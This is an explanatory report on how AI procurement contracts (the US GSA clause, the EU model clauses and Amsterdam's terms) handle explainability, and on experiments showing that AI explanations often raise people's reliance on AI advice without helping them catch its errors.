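# Explainability clauses in AI contracts and their effect on human oversight

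## What does a buyer want from an explainable AI system?

An explainability clause is a contract term that obliges the supplier of an AI system to provide information about how the system works or why it produced a particular output. Such clauses exist because many AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and what they learn is often too complex for anyone to identify the rule behind a given result. Methods that try to explain these systems are known as explainable AI, or XAI. Buyers often say they want explanations to support human oversight, reasoning that a person who can see why a system reached a result should be better able to notice when the result is wrong. Experiments can test this claim about how people behave. Whether it holds depends first on who receives the explanation and what that person has to do with it.

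Food assistance in the United States is a current example. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, published by Newsweek, that the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which supports roughly 36 million people, had a payment error rate of 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. The rate includes both underpayments and overpayments, and most errors are unintentional. Under a new tax and spending law, most states with an error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that analyses cases and flags possible problems. Nevada's Division of Social Services chose the software company SAS, which announced the choice in June (SAS, 2026).

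SAS is the supplier, the firm that sells or integrates the AI system. A supplier may not have built the underlying model. The Division is the deployer, the organisation that buys the system and uses it in its own work. The operator is the person who sees the AI's output and can accept, change or reject it. In Michigan, which uses an AI case-reading tool, the operators are state employees who check cases line by line before the money goes out, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The affected person is the applicant whose benefits depend on the decision.

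Only the supplier and the deployer negotiate and sign the contract, though the operator and the affected person may have the most use for an explanation. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar gap in the European Union's AI Act, which places its duties on "providers" and "deployers" and barely addresses the operator's needs.

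### What each party would use an explanation for

The supplier's engineers want explanations for debugging, and for a long time they were the main audience. Interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that engineers and data scientists used explanations of single outputs mostly to audit models before release, and that few of these explanations reached end users. This still matters to a buyer because a method that helps an engineer debug a model may not help a caseworker spot an error in a particular case.

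The deployer needs to know whether the system works across thousands of cases, and which groups it works badly for. The reasons for individual outputs contribute little to this kind of audit. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out requests for benefit advances that may be fraudulent. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model flagged each age group with how often a human decision-maker then refused the advance. The model flagged requests from some age groups more often than requests from 35- to 44-year-olds, the comparison group, but a smaller share of those flags proved correct. A caseworker might not have noticed this from the reasons for any single flag. The department decided to retrain the model.

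The Michigan branch of the American Civil Liberties Union asked for similar evidence about the state's SNAP tool. In Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the branch's representative asked what evidence showed that the tool worked, and whether it made mistakes on complicated applications or those from second-language speakers.

Operators work through a queue of cases every day, so they need explanations that help them spot wrong outputs quickly. They may also have to pass the explanation on. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, describes workers who become the "explainer-of-record", answering to customers for decisions they did not make and whose reasoning they could not see. An explanation can meet the first need but not the second, since a caseworker might spot an error from a table of scores that would mean nothing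 to an applicant on the telephone.

Affected people want to be able to contest a decision. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes why a decision was made from whether it was correct, and argues that most accountability rules address only the first question. A loan applicant who is told the bank refused her for "insufficient credit history" still cannot check the data behind that reason, test whether a change would alter the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved disputes, challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart coded every case alone and attributes much of the gap to selection, so these figures cannot show that access causes success. The distinction between explaining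 a decision and establishing that it was correct does not depend on them.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formal documentation regulators and auditors demand may conflict with the simplicity end users want. A single person's needs also change over time. In an example from *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment tool when first learning to use it, and the reasons for one patient's score when treating that patient. A buyer who asks only for "an explainable system" has not specified which of these needs the system should meet.

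### The kinds of explanation on offer

Some models are simple enough to read. Amsterdam piloted one in 2023, a tool called Smart Check that labelled welfare applications as worth investigating or not. It drew on 15 data points, and the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's national algorithm register, promised that staff could see which data had led to a label. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports identified the model as an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type that adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so that a person can trace how a total came about. (The city no longer uses Smart Check.)

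When nobody can read the model directly, a supplier may offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. For example, if a system flags a household's food-benefit claim, a feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to that output, perhaps giving recent wages a high score and rent a low one. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system not to flag the claim, such as monthly wages being $200 lower.

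A newer kind of explanation is the reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes before giving its answer, or a summary of that text. A supplier can also provide source links, which take the caseworker to the payslip or the line of the application that the output is based on. General documentation describes the system as a whole, covering its training data, test results and the conditions under which it tends to fail.

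The research does not cover these evenly. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) observes that most experiments on AI decision support had tested feature-based explanations, and few had tested counterfactuals or examples. Source links may also need to be considered separately from the rest. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to report greater reliance on the system (a small correlation, r = 0.26), while use of the underlying evidence was associated with lower reliance. The direction of causation is unclear, since people who already doubt a system may be more likely to check the evidence.

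### From the contract to a corrected error

For an explanation to prevent a mistake, five conditions have to hold:

1. The supplier delivers it, to the operator's screen and not just to the procurement file.
2. It is faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the output and does not merely sound plausible.
3. The operator understands it.
4. It reveals errors, so that a wrong output looks different from a right one.
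5. It reaches someone with the time and authority to act.

The explanation serves its purpose only if all five links hold. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the rest, all five would hold in only 59% of cases. An operator may still catch an error without any explanation, from experience or from the file itself, but the chain covers only what the explanation adds.

Most of these conditions have counterparts in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight by researchers from several disciplines. In this framework, monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer detects and interprets it. Intervention then requires an overseer with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the circumstances.

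The fourth link is easy to overlook, because an explanation can be faithful and clear and still not help. Suppose the system flags a household because a wage database shows a new job, but the database has confused the applicant with someone of the same name. "Flagged because of new wages" accurately describes what the model did, but a caseworker couldn't detect the mix-up from it. They might if the explanation linked to the wage record, which shows a different date of birth. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments by Helena Vasconcelos, who concludes that designers of explanations for hard tasks should aim to make the AI's errors easy to spot.

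The fifth link depends more on the deployer than on the supplier. Amsterdam had one employee check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigate it, and someone from a different department make the final decision. An explanation that reaches only the first employee doesn't help the person who makes the final decision. Time matters as much as authority, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

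A deployer may even decide that operators should get no explanation. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of its fraud model, DWP describes sending staff a mixture of high-risk requests and control cases, without a risk rating and without telling them that a model made the referral, to guard against human bias. This includes automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. A caseworker who does not know of the suggestion can hardly defer to it, but also cannot notice anything odd about the model's reasons, so the department has to find the model's faults by audit. DWP built the model without a third party, so it had no supplier to bind by contract, but a buyer could make the same choice and negotiate for test data instead.

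### How to tell whether oversight has improved

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. The error detection rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the operator rejects. These terms all describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cautions that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. If caseworkers report more confidence in a tool after receiving explanations, the deployer still does not know whether they are better at rejecting its wrong outputs.

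A buyer needs separate counts of how users respond to the AI's right and wrong answers, because a fairly accurate system gives few wrong answers and a single overall figure hides how users respond to them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts them separately for cases in which the user at first disagreed with the AI. It defines overreliance as the fraction of the AI's wrong answers that the user switched to, and underreliance as the fraction of its right answers that the user did not switch to.

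Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how much it can hide. Take a decision with two possible answers, such as "flag" or "don't flag", so that rejecting a wrong output always produces the right decision. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of right outputs that the operator accepts, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts. Right decisions come from right outputs accepted and wrong outputs rejected, so

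team accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*)

and the error detection rate is 1 − *b*.

Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 cases with *p* = 0.9, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5. The AI is right 900 times and wrong 100 times. Caseworkers accept 720 of the right outputs and reject 50 of the wrong ones, so they make 770 right decisions. The office then adds an explanation that makes both right and wrong outputs more persuasive, raising *a* and *b* by 0.1 each.

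| Out of 1,000 cases | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 720 | 810 |
| Right outputs rejected | 180 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (errors caught) | 50 | 40 |
| Right decisions in total | 770 | 850 |

Overall accuracy has gone up by eight percentage points, but oversight has got worse, because the caseworkers now catch 40 errors instead of 50. The gain comes entirely from correct outputs that they no longer overturn. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the concern that, in the published experiments where explanations improved results, people may simply have trusted the AI more.

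The effect can be much larger than in this example. If *a* rises by Δ*a* and *b* by Δ*b*, accuracy changes by *p*·Δ*a* − (1 − *p*)·Δ*b*. At *p* = 0.9, accuracy improves whenever *b* rises by less than nine times as much as *a*. If *a* rises from 0.8 to 0.85 and *b* from 0.5 to 0.9, the office makes 775 right decisions, five more than at the start, but catches only 10 errors out of 100 instead of 50. At *p* = 0.99 the factor is 99, so overall accuracy becomes a poorer measure of the person checking the system as the system improves.

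A deployer might still prefer the 850, since eighty more right decisions would leave some applicants better off. But the AI would have got 900 right without the caseworkers, so if only accuracy mattered, the office should drop them as well as the explanation. Caseworkers who catch 50 of the AI's 100 errors improve on its accuracy only if they overturn fewer than 50 of its 900 right outputs. The formula also gives a small overpayment the same weight as wrongly cutting a family off from food assistance, and a buyer who wants human oversight presumably cares about the difference.

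People can also reach the same accuracy while behaving in opposite ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept half its outputs at random, which yields 50% accuracy. One kind of explanation leads them to accept only 30% of outputs, all of them correct. Another leads them to accept 90% and reject only correct outputs. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but people catch all of the AI's errors with the first explanation and none with the second.

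## What do AI contracts require suppliers to explain?

The wording of the contract largely determines whether the operator receives an explanation. If an agency bought a system with only a manual, its caseworker has no right to see the sources behind a particular output. Buyers' demands fall roughly into four kinds: general documentation, an explanation of each decision, a record of intermediate steps and sources, and a right to test the system.

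General documentation is mostly useful to the deployer, who can use it to decide whether to buy the system, which cases not to use it for and what to teach staff. A caseworker might learn from it that the tool does badly with self-employed applicants, but she cannot learn from it whether the result for a particular applicant is wrong.

An explanation of each decision helps affected people contest it and operators account for it. But it helps operators catch errors only if they can check the reasons.

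A record of intermediate steps matters for systems that do several things before they answer. Suppose an agency uses an assistant built on a language model to check whether a household qualifies for a benefit. The assistant looks up the income limits, compares them with the application and drafts a reply, but it has found last year's limits. A summary such as "compared the applicant's income with the limit" would not reveal the error, but a link to the page the assistant used would let the caseworker see the date. Sources are therefore probably more useful than a summary of the steps for catching errors in a queue of cases, although an investigator reconstructing a failure months later would want both.

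A right to test lets the buyer run its own cases through the system and count the wrong answers. This is the most direct way to find out how often the outputs are correct, and it requires the supplier to reveal very little about how the model works. It doesn't tell the buyer why the system produced those outputs, which Stewart treated as a separate question from whether they are correct.

### The American clause and its first draft

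The US General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts through which federal agencies buy goods and services. In March 2026 it published a draft AI clause, 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most of the draft concerns the ownership and security of government data, but one paragraph, headed "Human Oversight", requires the contractor to "provide a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability".

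The paragraph then set specific requirements for systems that use "reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes", meaning systems that work through a problem in steps, look things up or take actions of their own. Such a system had to summarise the steps between input and output, including its "decision points". If it chose among several models to handle a request, known as routing, it had to record which one it chose and why. It also had to show how it retrieved information and give complete source attribution, with direct links and relevant excerpts.

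The links and excerpts would expose the outdated income limits, but the draft was less strict about where they should appear. The information had to be accessible through the output, an audit trail and, "as applicable", the user interface. A supplier could argue that the user interface requirement did not apply to its product, and the summaries might then sit in a log that no caseworker opens.

The detailed list also did not help buyers of simpler systems. A scoring model like the one Amsterdam piloted has no retrieval or routing to report. For such a model, the contractor would have had to provide "a means" of human oversight, a phrase the draft did not define.

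A separate paragraph of the draft required the contractor to provide, on request, material on the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", its known biases and limitations, its performance metrics and whatever else the government needed to evaluate it. The duty covered "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a contractor could plausibly have refused to write anything new. The draft also barred the government from disclosing confidential documents unless the law specifically required it. An agency could therefore have held evidence of the tool's weaknesses without being free to show it to an applicant, or to an organisation like the one that questioned Michigan's SNAP tool.

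The draft's right to test was stronger. The government could run automated assessments at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", using its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or cases). Testing the deployed system matters because an assistant can behave differently once an integrator has added its own instructions and documents. The government did not have to share the benchmarks, which makes it harder for a supplier to tune a system to the test.

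None of this required the contractor to explain a decision to the person it affected. The contractor owed its obligations to "the Government", which the draft defined as any entity entitled to buy through GSA. An agency also could not easily have tailored the oversight paragraph for its own staff. The draft listed several paragraphs that the parties to an individual order could agree to supplement or revise, including those on data rights and privacy, but the list did not include human oversight or government testing.

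### From the June revision to the final clause

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, the revision was much narrower and covered only large language models that process government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models whose use was "incidental" to the purchase, a term the draft did not define. The duty to support oversight remained. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) lists tools for human oversight and traceability among the revision's requirements.

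The revision also added an exception that lets contractors withhold proprietary source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its outputs) and trade secrets. Withholding the source code and weights makes almost no difference to the operator, since no caseworker could find a mistaken benefit decision by reading a model's weights. The trade secret exception is more troublesome because suppliers can interpret it broadly. A company might treat its test results, or the rule by which it routes requests, as a trade secret, even though a buyer could use both.

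GSA issued the final text at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency adopted it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier and could also amend existing contracts.

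The duty to summarise intermediate steps remained in a weaker form. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, the contractor must summarise intermediate actions, routing decisions, retrieval sources and access by human reviewers, to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

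| | March 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general | Products with a large language model as a material feature, where government data goes into or comes out of the model |
| Steps | Summary of intermediate actions and decision points | Summary of intermediate actions, so far as the system performs and records them |
| Sources | Complete attribution, with links and excerpts | Retrieval sources |
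| Where the buyer finds them | Output, audit trail and, "as applicable", the user interface | A documented API, including an administrative audit trail |
| If the system lacks the capability | No exception | Best-effort development and an interim means |
| Tools for the buyer's own tests | Contractor must provide them | Contractor must make best efforts to provide them |

The disclaimer about faithfulness is sensible because it warns agencies not to read a log of actions as an explanation of why the model produced its answer, which is a separate and difficult question. A log can be useful without that explanation. For example, if it correctly records that the assistant opened last year's income limits, the caseworker has the information she needs.

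The qualification about recording is harder to defend. If a contractor must summarize only what its system records, it owes less when the system records less. The provision on missing capabilities limits this problem somewhat because it requires the contractor to try to build them. But a best-efforts duty is difficult to enforce, and the agency may not know what to ask for. Zava advises buyers to pull one summary during the pilot and check what is missing, which takes little effort and would reveal the gap before the buyer commits.

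The means of delivery has also moved further from the operator. An API lets one piece of software fetch data from another. Auditors and engineers can work with that, but a caseworker sees nothing until somebody builds a screen to display the data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the final clause requires contractors to provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the buyer configures the model. An agency could use that requirement to get the display built, but it would have to know that it wanted one.

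Some of the remaining documentation duties serve a different purpose. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order on political neutrality in AI models. Much of the public argument over the clause concerned these principles. Documents showing that a chatbot avoids partisan judgments might satisfy an auditor of that order, but a benefits office could not learn from them how often the chatbot misreads a payslip.

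Agencies keep their right to run automated benchmarks on the deployed system, and Will reports that they can now suspend its use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The benchmarks can estimate the AI's accuracy, but because they are automated, they can't measure how often operators catch its errors.

The clause does address changes to the system. Operators learn from experience where a tool tends to fail, but that knowledge can stop applying when the model is replaced. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor must also report any material change that degrades performance or truthfulness within seven days of identifying it. As Zava points out, the seven days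 start only when the contractor identifies the change, so agency staff may have used the altered system for some time before the agency is told.

### Amsterdam's terms and the European model clauses

European public buyers started from the citizen's point of view. In 2018 the city of Amsterdam drew up contract terms for buying algorithmic systems that distinguished three kinds of openness. Procedural transparency covers the system's purpose, the choices its makers made and the data they used. Technical transparency covers its inner workings, including source code. Explainability means being able to tell an individual how the system reached a particular outcome. The division helps in negotiations because a supplier that won't disclose its source code can still agree to the other two. GSA's trade-secret exception addresses the same conflict by listing what a contractor may withhold, whereas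 Amsterdam's terms specified what a supplier had to provide even if the code stayed confidential.

The EU model contractual clauses for buying AI grew out of Amsterdam's terms. Experts working with the European Commission published a draft in 2023, when the AI Act was still under negotiation, and a revised version in 2025 that matches the Act as adopted. The clauses are voluntary templates that a public body attaches to an ordinary contract. The full version covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version covers the rest.

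Three provisions of the 2023 high-risk draft concern explanation. The first requires the supplier to make the system transparent enough for the public organisation to reasonably understand how it functions. The second requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The supplier must also put measures in place that enable the people assigned to oversight to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. These two provisions closely follow Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act.

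The third provision covers individual decisions and comes almost directly from Amsterdam. If the public organisation requests it, the supplier must help explain to the people concerned how the system reached an outcome. The explanation must at least identify the main factors behind the outcome and the changes to the input that would have produced a different one, which is roughly a feature attribution plus a counterfactual explanation.

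That is a more definite promise than anything in the GSA clause, but it works best for systems that score a fixed list of inputs. If the input is a ten-page letter, many small changes to the text might alter the result, and most of them would be uninformative to the applicant. Even a scoring model may have dozens of valid counterfactuals, and the supplier could give a refused applicant one that is true but of little use, such as that she would have qualified with two more children.

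A duty to explain on request also comes too late for detecting errors. It suits an applicant who disputes a refusal, usually some weeks afterwards. A caseworker with forty files to clear in a day will not ask the supplier to explain each one. Reasons shown on her screen would have to come from the provisions on transparency and oversight, which leave the specific measures to annexes.

### Who has to understand, and how would anyone know?

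The European clauses specify who each explanation is for. The transparency provision covers the public organisation, the oversight provision the people assigned to oversee the system, and the provision on individual decisions the people affected. This is an improvement on "the Government", because a supplier is unlikely to satisfy the oversight provision by sending a technical manual to the procurement department.

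The clauses are much weaker on proof of compliance. "Reasonably understand" sets a standard without a procedure for checking whether anyone has met it. The wording also leaves open whether an organisation understands a system when its data scientist does or only when its caseworkers do. Understanding doesn't guarantee the behaviour that oversight requires, either. A caseworker could know the system's limitations and still accept every wrong output. The oversight provision comes closer to behaviour, because interpreting and overriding outputs are things people do. But it only obliges the supplier to *enable* them, and a supplier can claim to have done so even if the person using the system never overrides it.

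The GSA clause avoids this difficulty by requiring records, and anyone can check that these exist, for example by seeing whether the API returns a list of sources. The American wording is therefore easier to enforce, but the European wording is closer to what a buyer wants from oversight. Neither includes a test of whether operators reject wrong outputs.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor at the University of Bristol who studies public procurement, has criticised the EU clauses for favouring technical explanation and for leaving key annexes blank. These problems compound each other. The body of the contract sets general standards, and the parties are meant to use the annexes to specify what the supplier must build to make the system transparent and open to oversight. A small municipality buying its first AI system may have nobody who can write that text, so it will probably accept the supplier's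 proposal. The supplier's engineers will tend to propose the technical explanations they already produce for themselves.

There is a reasonable case for leaving blanks in the template, because a radiologist and a benefits caseworker need different things from an explanation. A single annex for both would be either too vague to enforce or wrong for one of them. Methods also change quickly, so a template that had prescribed a particular technique in 2023 might have been unsuitable for buyers of language models by 2025. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, has also published sample AI clauses as a starting point for parties to adapt.

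This argument supports letting each buyer decide the content of an explanation. It is less convincing as a reason to omit any method of checking whether the explanation worked, because hospitals and benefits offices face much the same problem there. On this point Sanchez-Graells seems to be right, since an empty annex leaves the hardest part of the drafting to the buyer, who usually knows least about the system.

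### Models that the supplier did not build

A supplier may be unable to comply with even a well-drafted clause. Many suppliers are integrators, which license a model from a developer and build a product around it. They may know little more about the model's inner workings than the agency does.

The March draft made the contractor responsible for its provider's compliance with the whole clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of firms that sell to the federal government, warned in its response that unnecessarily burdensome requirements can drive companies out of the market and leave agencies with less access to innovation.

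In June GSA tried to spread the duties along the supply chain. Its revision defined four roles, each with its own companion clause: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it (this report uses "operator" differently), the integrator that adapts it and the service provider that delivers the finished product. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) observed that these obligations would reach companies that were not parties to the main contract.

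The coalition still objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that integrators cannot compel the disclosure of intermediate steps, which the draft required. Crowell & Moring's advice to contractors suggests that the difficulty is real. The firm told them to check whether their existing agreements with developers and hosts allowed them to pass the obligations on or would have to be renegotiated.

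The objection is persuasive for the model's reasoning but much less so for retrieval and routing. For example, an integrator might build a benefits assistant on a licensed model. The integrator wrote the software that searches the agency's policy documents and sends each request to one model or another, so it can record which document the assistant opened and where the request went. It can see only what the developer chooses to return about what happens inside the licensed model. The retrieval record is still useful to buyers because it identifies the sources, which are the part of the record that a caseworker can check most easily.

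The objectors are also sellers, and every disclosure duty costs them money. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major complaints about the June draft, though the complaints in her report cover much more than explanation. The objection may still be valid, but the sellers' financial interest gives a buyer reason to ask for the licence terms instead of taking the integrator's word for what they forbid.

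The buyer has a strong opposing interest, because if an integrator with a commercial relationship cannot get information from a developer, a single agency that has no contract with that developer is even less likely to. Large public buyers can change this to some extent. Requiring every federal integrator to pass on certain information gives developers that want federal business a reason to supply it. That leverage weakens if the rule excuses any contractor whose developer declines.

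The final clause largely adopted the sellers' position. GSA dropped the four roles. Obligations now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them. Nvidia's head of external affairs had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This principle is sound for protecting data, but it leaves a gap in what suppliers must explain, because a model's developer knows the most about its training and weaknesses. If an integrator downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles government data and so seems to owe the agency nothing under the clause, not even a list of the model's known limitations.

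Notice of changes also depends on third parties. When a third party decides to retire a model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

Testing avoids much of this problem. Even if an integrator cannot explain how a licensed model reaches its answers, it can let the agency run a thousand closed cases through the finished product and compare the results with decisions the agency knows to be correct. The agency learns which kinds of case the product gets wrong, and the developer reveals no secrets. The agency could then mix some of those cases into its caseworkers' ordinary queue and count how many of the errors they catch. The GSA clause provides for automated assessments of the model, but the agency would have to arrange this test of its caseworkers itself.

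## Do explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes?

Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same AI advice, showing an explanation to only one group, and comparing what each group does when the advice is wrong. In most of the recent experiments, the explanation made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. Overall accuracy often rose because the AI was usually right, but people did not catch more of its errors and sometimes caught fewer.

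Earlier studies had similar results. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks that included questions from the Law School Admission Test. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues report in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) that explanations in that study made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. Also in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied models simple enough to read directly. They found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they focused on the model's reasoning and paid less attention to the case itself. A readable model's explanation is already accurate, so a buyer could not have solved this problem by demanding a more faithful one.

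Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) gave clinicians written cases with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The researchers added explanations that should have exposed the bias, but these did not reliably stop clinicians from following the model.

### The same advice with and without reasons

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most detailed recent tests in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 written cases each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible medicines, first on their own and again after seeing advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. About half the students, chosen at random, also saw the model's reasons. The advice was right 73% of the time, while the students had scored about 62% on similar questions without help. Accurate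 answers earned the students more money and increased a donation to patients.

When the advice was right, students who saw reasons put 93.7% of their points on the correct medicine on average, compared with 87.4% for students who saw only the recommendation. When the advice was wrong, they put 9.4% on the correct medicine, compared with 14.3%. So the reasons removed about a third of the weight that students still gave to the right answer after bad advice. (These figures measure belief and are not error detection rates. A student could reject the AI's medicine and still choose wrongly among the other four.)

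An example from the study shows why the reasons helped so little in catching errors. A 68-year-old man who has had a heart attack in the past needs a drug for his blood lipids. The AI gives atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right choice and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation compares his cholesterol and triglyceride values with the recommended targets and cites the rule that patients at very high risk should get a statin such as atorvastatin first. A student who already knows the treatment guidelines could check that reasoning, but anyone else would find it just as convincing if the correct answer were fenofibrate.

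Khanna and colleagues also varied whether students saw a single recommendation or probabilities like these. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. The paper concludes that probabilities make the harm worse. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 3.2 points on the 3.5-point gap between the two effects. Students who saw both probabilities and explanations were also slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation without explanations (10.4%). Probabilities seem to have protected students somewhat from wrong advice, and explanations seem to have removed most of that protection.

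Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found a similar trade-off among people without medical training. Their 623 participants each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

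Given only the AI's prediction, participants were 8.6 points more accurate than when unaided if the AI was right, and 14.6 points less accurate if it was wrong. With the written explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1. Heat maps (up 9.5, down 15.3) and similar images (up 10.9, down 17.0) fell in between. The more a type of explanation helped people when the AI was right, the more it hurt them when the AI was wrong. One would expect this if the explanations differed mainly in how persuasive they were.

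The AI rarely invented anything in its written explanations. When it mistook a mole for melanoma, it cited the usual warning signs, such as "the shape of one half does not match the other half", for features that were only partly present or hard to see. A dermatologist could judge whether the mole was asymmetrical enough to matter, but a layperson would probably look again, see some asymmetry and feel reassured that the AI was right.

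Mishra and colleagues ran their own experiment on a more ordinary task. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed used cars but were not dealers or professional appraisers. Each person judged whether the asking price in 16 real listings was reasonable or too high, using the photographs and technical details in the listing and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time.

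Participants who saw a written explanation accepted 74.6% of the AI's correct advice, compared with 69.9% among those who did not. They rejected 37.7% of its wrong advice, compared with 40.0% among those without an explanation. The difference in rejecting wrong advice could easily be due to chance, so explanations did not measurably help or hurt error detection here.

| Experiment | What it measured | AI right: without → with explanation | AI wrong: without → with explanation | Overall effect of explanation |
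|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues, 257 medical students | Points placed on the correct medicine | 87.4% → 93.7% | 14.3% → 9.4% | +3.3 points |
| Xu and colleagues, 623 laypeople (written explanations) | Change from unaided accuracy | +8.6 → +13.4 points | −14.6 → −21.1 points | +2.9 points |
| Mishra and colleagues, 240 used-car buyers | Share of correct decisions | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% (not significant) | +2.9 points |

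The overall gains are almost identical, although the experiments used different tasks, models and measures. The results for wrong advice don't support the idea that explanations work by exposing errors, but a buyer who saw only the overall gains would still conclude that explanations work.

### What people do with an explanation

One explanation for these results is that people read the reasons instead of checking the case. A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose, offers some evidence. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 real entries to a global health competition. The evaluators passed or failed each entry using a rubric with objective and subjective criteria. Some worked without AI, some saw a GPT-4 recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written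 rationale.

The evaluators screened actual applications in the first round of an organisation's selection process, which is closer to real oversight than judging photographs of moles for an online survey. A benefits caseworker who checks a flagged file does something similar, but usually has firmer rules to apply.

The rationale made no difference when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, evaluators who saw the rationale followed the AI 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. Evaluators can check objective criteria against the entry, but judgments about quality leave more room for persuasion.

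The increased agreement did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, covers 3,002 screening decisions and found that they were no better with the rationales than with the recommendations alone. It also found signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

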